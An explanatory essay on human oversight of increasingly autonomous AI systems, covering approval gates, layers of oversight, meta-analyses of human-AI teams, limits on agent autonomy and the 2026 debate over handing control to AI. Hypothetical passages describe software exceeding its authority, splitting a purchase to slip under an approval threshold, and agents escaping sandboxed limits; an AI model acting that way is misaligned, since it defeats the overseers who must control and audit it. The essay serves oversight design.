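# Human oversight of increasingly autonomous systems

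## What human oversight is and what it watches over

Human oversight of autonomous systems means monitoring machines that act without a person deciding each step, and intervening when something goes wrong. Researchers have studied versions of it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Many of the systems that now need oversight pass decisions to one another.

Suppose a storm closes a motorway. A haulage company's routing software sends its driverless lorries on a longer route. A food manufacturer's purchasing software detects the delay, cancels the order and buys the same ingredient elsewhere at a higher price. Several other manufacturers run the same software, so the price climbs within minutes. A trading firm's program buys because the price is rising. A lender's program recalculates a small bakery chain's costs at the new price and cuts its credit limit. Each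 program did roughly what its owner set it up to do, but no person chose any of these steps.

### Autonomous systems and the people near them

Every program in that chain is an autonomous system, meaning a machine system that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. The term covers both a lorry's driving computer and a fixed set of trading rules. "AI agent" is a narrower term for a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. It plans, acts, observes the result and repeats until it meets a goal.

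A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves. The point where the system waits for that decision is called an approval gate. A person is on the loop when the system acts while the person watches and can intervene. A purchasing manager who must confirm every change of supplier is in the loop, while one who follows the changes on a screen and can halt them is on it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made the same distinction. Lauber-Rönsberg also listed systems that only support a human decision, and human review of an output after someone contests it. In this account, monitoring can cover every output or only a sample.

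The more work a system does between human checks, the more an overseer on the loop has to follow. For AI agents, that amount of work is growing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached a "time horizon" of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

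METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an agent's time horizon by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete at a stated rate of success, not by how long the agent runs. The usual rate is 50%, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon should fail about half the tasks of that length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

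Agents can take much less time to do a task than a person would. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An overseer who is away for an hour may therefore return to work that would have taken a person days.

Figures from daily use are lower than METR's but are moving in the same direction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its internal research tasks. In October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the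 four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed definition of human oversight. The paper grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar and has twenty authors from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it.

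Oversight must be deliberate. A clerk who happens to notice a strange invoice helps the company, but oversight requires the company to assign someone to look, train that person and give the role a place in the organisation. An overseer is anyone with such an assignment. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention ranges from correcting a single output to halting a process or retraining the whole system, and it requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to correct it.

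The definition also ties effectiveness to results. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature on every decision proves nothing by itself. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The person must know enough about the current situation to take over safely.
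- **Error detection.** A person identifies inadequate behaviour while the system is still running normally, and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether this overseer can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.
- **Synergy.** A person overrides the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, to the point where the two together outperform either alone. Oversight at this level also has to limit the harm that overseers do by overriding good decisions.

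An organisation should know whether it is asking people to take over when a system fails or to detect errors while the system appears to be working. Someone waiting to take over needs a clear alarm and current skills, but a good alarm does not prepare anyone to detect those errors.

### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues separate a task from its oversight. Their main example is a hospital tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. The task layer contains the tool, the radiologists and emergency clinicians who use it, and the hospital's clinical protocols. The risks include missed bleeds, late diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own staff and technology. A senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a gradual change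 in how well the tool performs), and software records diagnoses for audit and flags possible mistakes.

The oversight layer usually needs to be divided further, and the paper argues for at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns. For example, a system designer who follows the tool across many scans may find a drift in accuracy that no single scan would have revealed, and retrain the tool. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. The paper describes compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, which fits this example poorly because patient reports arrive after the event.

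These layers describe roles, and one person may fill several. A radiologist who uses the tool is working in the task layer. Overriding a false alarm is real-time oversight, and reporting a run of similar false alarms provides evidence for systemic oversight. Higher up, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. In AI regulation, the provider is the organisation that builds the system, here the vendor, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the hospital.

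Oversight follows the same cycle in every layer: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, then monitor the effect. Gaube and colleagues set conditions for both monitoring and intervening. To monitor, overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. For example, a safety officer may see that a tool is failing but lack permission to suspend it, or a radiologist who has permission to intervene may not have time to open the scan.

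The paper applies its framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics by filling in a template for each. The hiring case exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is decent evidence that the framework helps people find gaps in a plan, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that use it suffer less harm, which is the paper's own test of effectiveness.

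### Oversight and direct control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Control is operational and constrains what a system does, either before or while it runs. Oversight is either a management and policy function or takes place after the fact, through review, appeals or the reporting of near misses.

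Control and oversight can each exist without the other. A car's fuel injection runs too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance and enforce them in the design. This works because they know the whole system and the conditions it will meet. It is much harder when the context changes or when nobody has bounded what the system may do, as is usual with a general-purpose AI agent. An anomaly detector that alerts a person provides oversight without control if that person cannot stop the process. Such a detector is of little use, and Manheim and Homewood argue that all oversight meant to prevent harm depends on some control.

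The two papers disagree about whether stopping a live system counts as oversight. Manheim and Homewood treat watching the system as a form of oversight and stopping it as control. Gaube and colleagues count both as oversight, as does the European Union's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to intervene while a system is in use. The broader definition is useful for staffing, because the same person usually does both. The narrower definition is better for finding faults in an arrangement, because it distinguishes a company that has a spending cap but nobody reading the logs from one that has a full-time log reader but no way to block a payment.

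The boundary of the system is also partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe the inspector as an outside check on the line or as one component of a larger system. The choice changes who has to account for the inspector's mistakes, even though the factory is the same. Manheim and Homewood want managers to state in writing how they supervise the system and what the supervision is for.

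### Integrity and integration

Overseers try to preserve the system's integrity. A system has integrity when it does only what its owner authorised, people can trust its records, and its failures stay contained.

The owner of the purchasing software in the storm example may have authorised it to buy from approved suppliers up to a fixed sum. If it opens an account with an unknown supplier, it has exceeded its authority, even if the price is excellent. Its records should let someone else establish what it bought, what information it used and whose instructions it followed. An agent's own summary of its work is weak evidence for this, since an error in the work can carry over into the summary. Even a complete log has limits because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, an audit of past errors succeeds only if the procedure can identify what happened. Containment limits the harm from a false price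 to one bad order for the manufacturer.

A system can pass on the first two counts and fail on the third. In the storm example, every program could have stayed within its authority and kept flawless records, and the bakery would still have lost its credit, because the fault was in the connections between the programs.

Connecting systems adds shared dependencies. The manufacturers looked like independent buyers, but they ran the same software, so they reacted to the same signal at the same moment. A shared AI model, cloud host or price feed has a similar effect, and an overseer inside one firm may not know that other firms depend on it too.

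Errors can also pass from one program to the next, because one program's output becomes another's input, generally as a bare figure. The lender's software received a price with nothing to show whether it reflected a real shortage or a few hours of identical purchasing decisions. Each program along the way can use the figure as if it were correct, and the people overseeing that program have no obvious reason to doubt it.

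Nobody sees the whole chain of events, because the haulier's overseer watches lorries and the lender's watches credit decisions. Gaube and colleagues observe that monitoring gets worse when the relevant signals are hidden, delayed or fragmented across systems, and that signals which arise far from a failure are hard to connect to it. They add that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that no component explains, and that real-time oversight of such groups may be infeasible. Their definition allows for oversight spread across several organisations, but their radiology example involves only a hospital and its vendor, who have a contract and can contact each other directly, unlike the haulier and the bakery. Even if the haulier's overseer had stopped every lorry, the bakery's credit would not have been restored. The lender's overseer could have restored it without ever learning about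 the storm.

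## Reasons for and against keeping people in the loop

The lender in the storm example could have required a loan officer to approve every cut in a customer's credit limit. The officer might have noticed something odd in the price of one ingredient and kept the bakery's limit unchanged, or might have approved two hundred cuts that day without opening a file. The usual arguments for keeping a person in the loop depend on different assumptions about this officer, so evidence against one argument may not weaken another.

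| Argument for a person | What has to be true | Must the person judge better than the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| People catch errors that machines share | The person and the machine go wrong in different cases, and the person can tell which outputs are wrong | Yes, in the cases where they disagree |
| People handle situations that the designers did not foresee | Someone notices the situation and knows what to do about it | Yes, in those situations |
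| Some choices need a human author | The choice exercises authority over other people, and a person really makes it | No |
| Someone must be answerable | That person could have changed the outcome | No |
| People affected need someone to appeal to | Whoever hears the appeal considers new facts and can change the result | Not on average, only in the cases that people bring |
| Delegated power should stay recoverable | People keep the means and the skill to take it back | No |

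### Catching errors and handling surprises

A second program is a poor check on the first if both run on the same AI model, because whatever misled one will probably mislead the other. A person has learned from different experience and may have different information. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false nuclear alarm. The paper dates the alarm to 1980, but the news story it cites is about one in 1979. Warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the alarm against other warning systems and found it was false.

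The people helped because they had a separate source of information. Someone who could see only the faulty screen could not have helped, and a program connected to the other warning systems could have made the same comparison. The case is therefore a stronger argument for independent checks than for human ones. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first can also easily lose their independence, because they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

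A standard argument for human oversight is that people can respond to situations a system's designers did not foresee. An algorithm follows rules fixed in advance, so the argument goes, and cannot adapt to a new or marginal case, while a judge or social worker can consider circumstances that no rule mentions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sets out this argument before criticising the policies that rely on it. Designers' tests may not reveal these failures. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases. A doctor can notice a patient the software has missed, but only by examining patients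 who triggered no alert.

The contrast between rigid rules and flexible people fits the risk scores that Green studied better than it fits AI agents, which make new plans as circumstances change. For agents, the claim has to be that people still do some kinds of unfamiliar work better. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) offers some support, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This evidence covers one kind of work, and agents are improving quickly, so an organisation that relies on such a gap has to keep measuring it.

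### What review does to accuracy

A human reviewer can correct most of a system's errors and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 credit decisions and gets 100 wrong. A loan officer reviews them all and corrects 80 of the 100 errors, but also overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which creates 99 new errors. The lender ends up with 119 wrong decisions instead of 100.

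Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the software got 27% of its decisions wrong and an officer corrected 80% of those errors, the officer could wrongly overturn almost 30% of the correct decisions before review did net harm. If the software got only 1% wrong and the officer still corrected 80% of the errors, that limit would fall to about 0.8%. A reviewer of a very accurate machine therefore has to be very careful about overriding it.

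The formula gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally serious. If a missed error can kill someone and a needless override wastes ten minutes, a reviewer may be worth having even if they increase the total number of errors.

Experiments show that human review can improve or worsen results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper compared performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples.

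People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, an organisation that knew which was better, and cared only about the performance the researchers measured, should have used that one alone.

Results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it beat the better of the two by 0.19. The 34 results for creation tasks were too few to rule out a true difference of zero, but the gap between the two task types was statistically significant. A person at an approval gate chooses between yes and no, which is a decision task.

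Relative skill made a larger difference. When people alone outperformed AI alone, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI by itself. One team in the sample had run the same experimental design on several tasks, with AI that was 73% accurate in both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
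| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, the argument for keeping people in the loop to catch errors is strongest for tasks that people do better than the machine, and there are fewer of those each year as AI improves.

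In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to how an approval gate works. The experiments are less informative about rare disasters because they measured average performance on ordinary cases. A reviewer whose only value is stopping one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions would barely change that average.

An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found similar results for newer AI. It covered only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and used an almost entirely different set of studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. All the studies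 were peer reviewed, which takes time, so many of the models they tested are probably well behind current ones.

In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when they did not. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm result. The newer comparison is exploratory, and other features of the experiments may explain the difference, but it suggests that an overseer should check something the machine cannot check instead of making the same judgment a second time. The loan officer, for example, might phone the bakery.

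### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Many people would object to a prison sentence that no person had decided on, even if a program could predict better than any judge which defendants would reoffend. Green cites both a philosophical argument that justice for an individual requires human judgment wherever a decision involves ethics and context, and studies in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

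The objection applies much better to sentencing or taking a child into care than to ordering flour, and Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. People can also make the decision earlier in the process. A parliament, for example, sets tax rates, and nobody minds that a computer applies them. Nor does the objection justify adding a person who only signs, because a judge who adopts the program's recommendation every time has not decided the sentence in any way that should matter to the defendant.

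Accountability requires a person who can explain a harm, accept a penalty for it and put it right. A program cannot usefully be punished, so people or the organisations they run must be accountable. But the accountable person need not approve each decision, just as the head of a food company answers for a contaminated jar without having inspected it. Adding a reviewer can even weaken accountability if the reviewer takes the blame for decisions that others could have prevented.

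An appeal lets the affected person supply information that an automated system lacked. For example, a bakery owner appealing a lender's automated decision may know that flour prices will return to normal by Friday. A loan officer who hears this can improve on the program's decision without being a better judge of credit in general. The program could use this information if its designers allowed for it, but the officer can also decide that the rule itself makes no sense in this case.

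Green points out that appeals often fail in practice. The affected person has to start the appeal after the harm has occurred, and may not know they have the right to appeal or have the means to do so. Remedies can also be slow. People often receive no notice of an automated decision and have no real chance to inspect or challenge it. The argument for appeal therefore supports giving people notice, reasons and access to someone who can reverse the result. It gives little support to requiring a person to approve decisions in advance, since most of those decisions would never have led to a complaint.

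The argument from recoverable power is that an organisation should be able to take back a task it has given to a machine, even if the machine looked clearly better at first, because it may later find that the machine was worse than it seemed or that conditions have changed. This requires both an off switch and people who can still do the work, and Green notes that automation can cause human skills to deteriorate. A lender that has employed no loan officers for ten years would be unable to assess loans if it turned off its program. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes a broader version of this worry from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People could stay in practice by deciding some cases themselves, without having to approve the machine's decisions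 in the others.

### Speed, and AI that oversees AI

Requiring human approval can delay urgent action. A driverless lorry cannot wait for permission to brake. A security program that detects an intruder can isolate the affected computer in a second, but if it needs approval, the intruder can keep working until someone responds. Such cases may become more common. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted in a lecture that security incidents involving AI would worsen in severity, scale and speed, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*.

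An approval gate is justified when the reviewer is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. The harm from delay is easy to overlook because it is usually less visible than a disaster that follows a wrong approval. Delay can also be useful in itself. In the storm example, an hour's wait before each purchase would have slowed the price rise even if the purchasing managers didn't understand its cause.

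People can't read everything that fast agents produce, so one view is that only AI can oversee AI, with a second AI reading the output and flagging problems. The 2026 meta-analysis is an example. AI agents screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers to examine in full, accepted 420 and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. They also built a second agent from a different model family to review larger samples, and the two agents agreed well.

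The agreement between models from different families does not establish accuracy, because they may still make similar errors and nobody compared the results with an independent standard. The 30 papers at each stage were too few to estimate reliably how often the agents went wrong. So AI can do the reading, but a small, careful sample of human work is still the best available test of a machine reviewer, at least in tasks where people can recognise a right answer. The word "only" is also too strong, because built-in limits such as a spending cap need no human or AI reviewer.

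None of this answers the arguments from authorship or answerability. The bakery's owner could not hold an AI reviewer responsible, even if it made no mistakes.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Green criticizes laws and policies that let governments use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of tool, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output, which is much narrower than Gaube and colleagues' definition.

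Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine. Others require that a person have discretion to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, which in most accounts means that overseers can override the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much.

Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a token reviewer, and most high-stakes government systems already have a person making the final decision. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake and overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention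 rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations meant to make oversight meaningful have in some experiments led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

Green argues that when people wrongly assume oversight works, bad algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and responsibility shifts from the officials who chose them to the front-line staff who use them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised problems with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. In such cases, Green says, agencies should improve algorithms that need frequent correction, or stop using them if they can't be improved.

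The evidence on accuracy is strong, and both meta-analyses fit it, but it is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. Green mentions an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in child welfare, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. People also corrected a machine very well in the bird classification task. It might be fairer to say that oversight fails by default and works under conditions that somebody has to create and test, such as relevant expertise and information that the machine lacks.

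There is less evidence for the political conclusion. A survey of policy documents can show what the policies require, but not how many agencies adopted a bad algorithm because a person would be supervising it. *Loomis* is a good example of the reasoning Green describes, but it is only one case, and refusing human oversight would not by itself have kept COMPAS out of court.

Most of Green's evidence also concerns whether people make better decisions, so it doesn't weaken the reasons for human involvement that don't depend on accuracy. Given that evidence, though, an agency that wants a human reviewer for due process should say so, and should not count the reviewer as a defence against errors.

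Green's alternative would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. People would judge the choice of system instead of each case, which would give them time to think. This would suit a benefits office that adopts one scoring tool every few years better than a company that changes its AI agents every few weeks, although the demand for evidence applies equally well to both.

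### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. They rank agents in five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it selects tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes new code and runs it.

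To reach that conclusion, the paper examines how giving an agent more control affects 14 values, including safety, privacy, efficiency and fairness. Some benefits increase along with the risks, since an agent with more freedom can be more helpful and may save time if it is accurate. For safety, security and privacy, the paper finds that more autonomy only adds risk. It explains that developers who control which code an agent runs can block dangerous actions in advance, for instance by cutting off communication with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can find routes they did not foresee.

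This is a good reason for caution about unrestricted code, but a weaker argument for a general ban, because Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways. In their table of levels, it covers any agent that creates and runs new code, which would include the coding agents that programmers now use every day. In their introduction, it covers only agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that second definition, a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment is not fully autonomous, as long as it cannot get out.

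The method is also limited because it does not measure harm at each level of autonomy. The paper classifies statements from product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research, and reasons about their consequences. Even if risk always rises with autonomy, the best level also depends on how fast the benefits rise. The paper's claim that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now. Its recommendation is easier to defend today. It calls for semi-autonomous agents with reliable overrides and ways to verify that they stay within their limits. The paper gives a similar response to people who want artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities), arguing that people should keep some control over it if it is built.

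Kapoor and colleagues are more worried than Mitchell and colleagues about controls that only preserve existing arrangements. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They value institutions as a source of stability but criticise people who treat every existing profession and process as fixed. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. They also cite clinical trials, which will slow the arrival of new medicines however quickly AI discovers them. They think researchers should ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less useful.

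Some approval gates prevent harm, but others remain because a department has always signed that form, so it is worth asking which kind a given gate is. Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad set of defences against AI risks, with much more attention to resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb failures. An organisation that could recover from a bad decision within an hour would have less need for a person to approve it beforehand.

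### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should eventually hand some decisions to machines permanently. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should be turned over to AI, but that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

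Supporters of handing control to AI argue that once statistics establish that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, or not at all. By the same reasoning, they argue, if an AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

The argument works for driving because nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a better result, crashes are easy to count, and the passenger still chooses the destination. A machine that decides how to distribute money or which risks a country should take is also choosing the goals. People disagree about those goals, so no safety record can establish that the machine is choosing well. Supporters who extend the argument to such decisions would have to show that the right to decide has no value apart from the quality of the decisions.

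Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Castro, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Ball calls the view they oppose the "silent consensus" and explained that people in the industry share it because they think a handover is inevitable, whether or not they like it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who said that permanent human disempowerment was not his preference, but that he could see no alternative after superintelligence and that it was better than everyone dying. These anecdotes don't establish how common the view is.

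Ball rejects the claim of inevitability and points out that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than its believers would have predicted. But Ball also conceded, according to The Harvard Crimson, that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people. This seriously weakens any defence of human control that relies on voluntary choice, since a firm that keeps its loan officers could lose its customers to one that does not.

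On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, is clearly desirable in many cases. He would still slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

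Amodei's distinction is useful at the extremes, but much ordinary automation lies between them. Recalculating the bakery's credit limit is a task to the lender, but the owner sees a decision, made without their say, by an institution with power over the business. If enough lenders, insurers, employers and public offices automate such tasks from beginning to end, machines will make many of the decisions that shape people's lives, even though nobody voted to give them that power.

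On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

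Perplexity measures only the model, so someone would have to separately establish the score at which human monitoring starts to fail. The proposal does not yet set the first limit. Constantin notes that it also leaves open who would check that companies comply and what would happen to those that do not.

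## Choosing which decisions a person must review

A food manufacturer's purchasing software might take several thousand actions a day, while the people overseeing it have time to review about fifty. Unless the manufacturer chooses those fifty carefully, most will be routine orders for ingredients it buys every week. To choose well, it can list the kinds of action the software can take, rate each one, and decide how much review each needs.

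### Listing and rating the actions

The list has to cover what the system can do, including things its owner never expects it to do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls this the agent's "action-space", which depends on the agent's tools and the permissions that come with them. If the purchasing software can log in to the accounts system, the list should include changing a supplier's bank details, even if nobody has ever asked the software to do that. Some agents operate a whole computer through its screen and browser and can do almost anything there that a person could. Their owners have to restrict that access before they can write a useful list.

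An approval rule also depends on what counts as one action. A manufacturer that requires approval for orders above $10,000 may never receive a request if the software splits a $50,000 purchase into ten smaller orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer program for its coding agent that avoids a similar problem by treating linked commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the program evaluates what the script does. The manufacturer could likewise apply its limit to the total ordered in a day.

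Five ratings cover most of what matters about an action:

| Rating | What to ask | Less need for review | More need for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | How much harm could a mistake do, to anyone? | Ordering too many labels | Buying an ingredient with an undeclared allergen |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo it, and at what cost? | Saving a draft order | Paying a stranger's account |
| Speed | Does harm arrive before a person could respond? | An order that ships next week | A bid in a live auction |
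| Novelty | How far is this from what the system usually does? | A weekly repeat order | A first order from an unknown supplier |
| Reach | Do the effects go beyond the organisation? | An internal stock forecast | A purchase large enough to move the market price |

A decision can be harder to reverse than it seems. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to undo once it creates obligations to someone else, such as a contract or a sale. The manufacturer can cancel an order in its own records within seconds, but the supplier may already have loaded the goods onto a lorry.

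Two actions of the same kind can differ in novelty and reach, so the software has to check both each time it acts. A flour order is routine in most weeks, but the one in the storm example was unusual because the price had jumped within minutes. A rule that sent a manager any order priced 20% above last month's average would have caught it.

### Four levels of review

Adding the five ratings into a single score would hide the combinations that determine whether an action needs approval. A high-stakes action can go ahead without approval if there is plenty of time to cancel it, while a small payment may need approval because nobody can get the money back.

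Prior approval suits actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, as long as the organisation can tolerate the delay. It is the only one of the four levels that can prevent harm from an action that takes full effect at once, but good actions must also wait for approval.

An overseer who monitors a system live and can veto its actions is "on the loop." This works when a person can notice a problem and respond before it causes harm. The manufacturer can create that time by holding each order for thirty minutes before sending it. Good orders then go out without anyone having to approve them, but a bad order will also go out if the overseer is away during those thirty minutes.

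Reviewing a random sample of actions afterwards suits frequent actions with small, reversible effects. It comes too late to prevent mistakes, but it measures how often the system makes them and can reveal patterns. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen actions and finds no faults, the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Finding no faults in 600 actions therefore suggests a rate below 0.5%. This assumes the reviewer spots every fault. A reviewer who spots only 40% of faults would have to check 1,500 actions and find none to support the same conclusion.

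Some actions need no review because their effects are trivial or already contained by a fixed limit. Others, such as a driverless lorry's braking, happen too fast for a person to approve or veto, however high the stakes, so people can only review samples of them later.

An organisation can also bar the system from some actions entirely. IMDA's guide includes a case study of Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses an AI agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Based on these scores, the agent resolves about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does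 not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems.

Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. But withdrawing someone's access two weeks later does not recover a file they have already copied. The case study reports the money saved on software licences but no error rates, so it illustrates the sorting method but does not show that Dayos sorted the decisions correctly.

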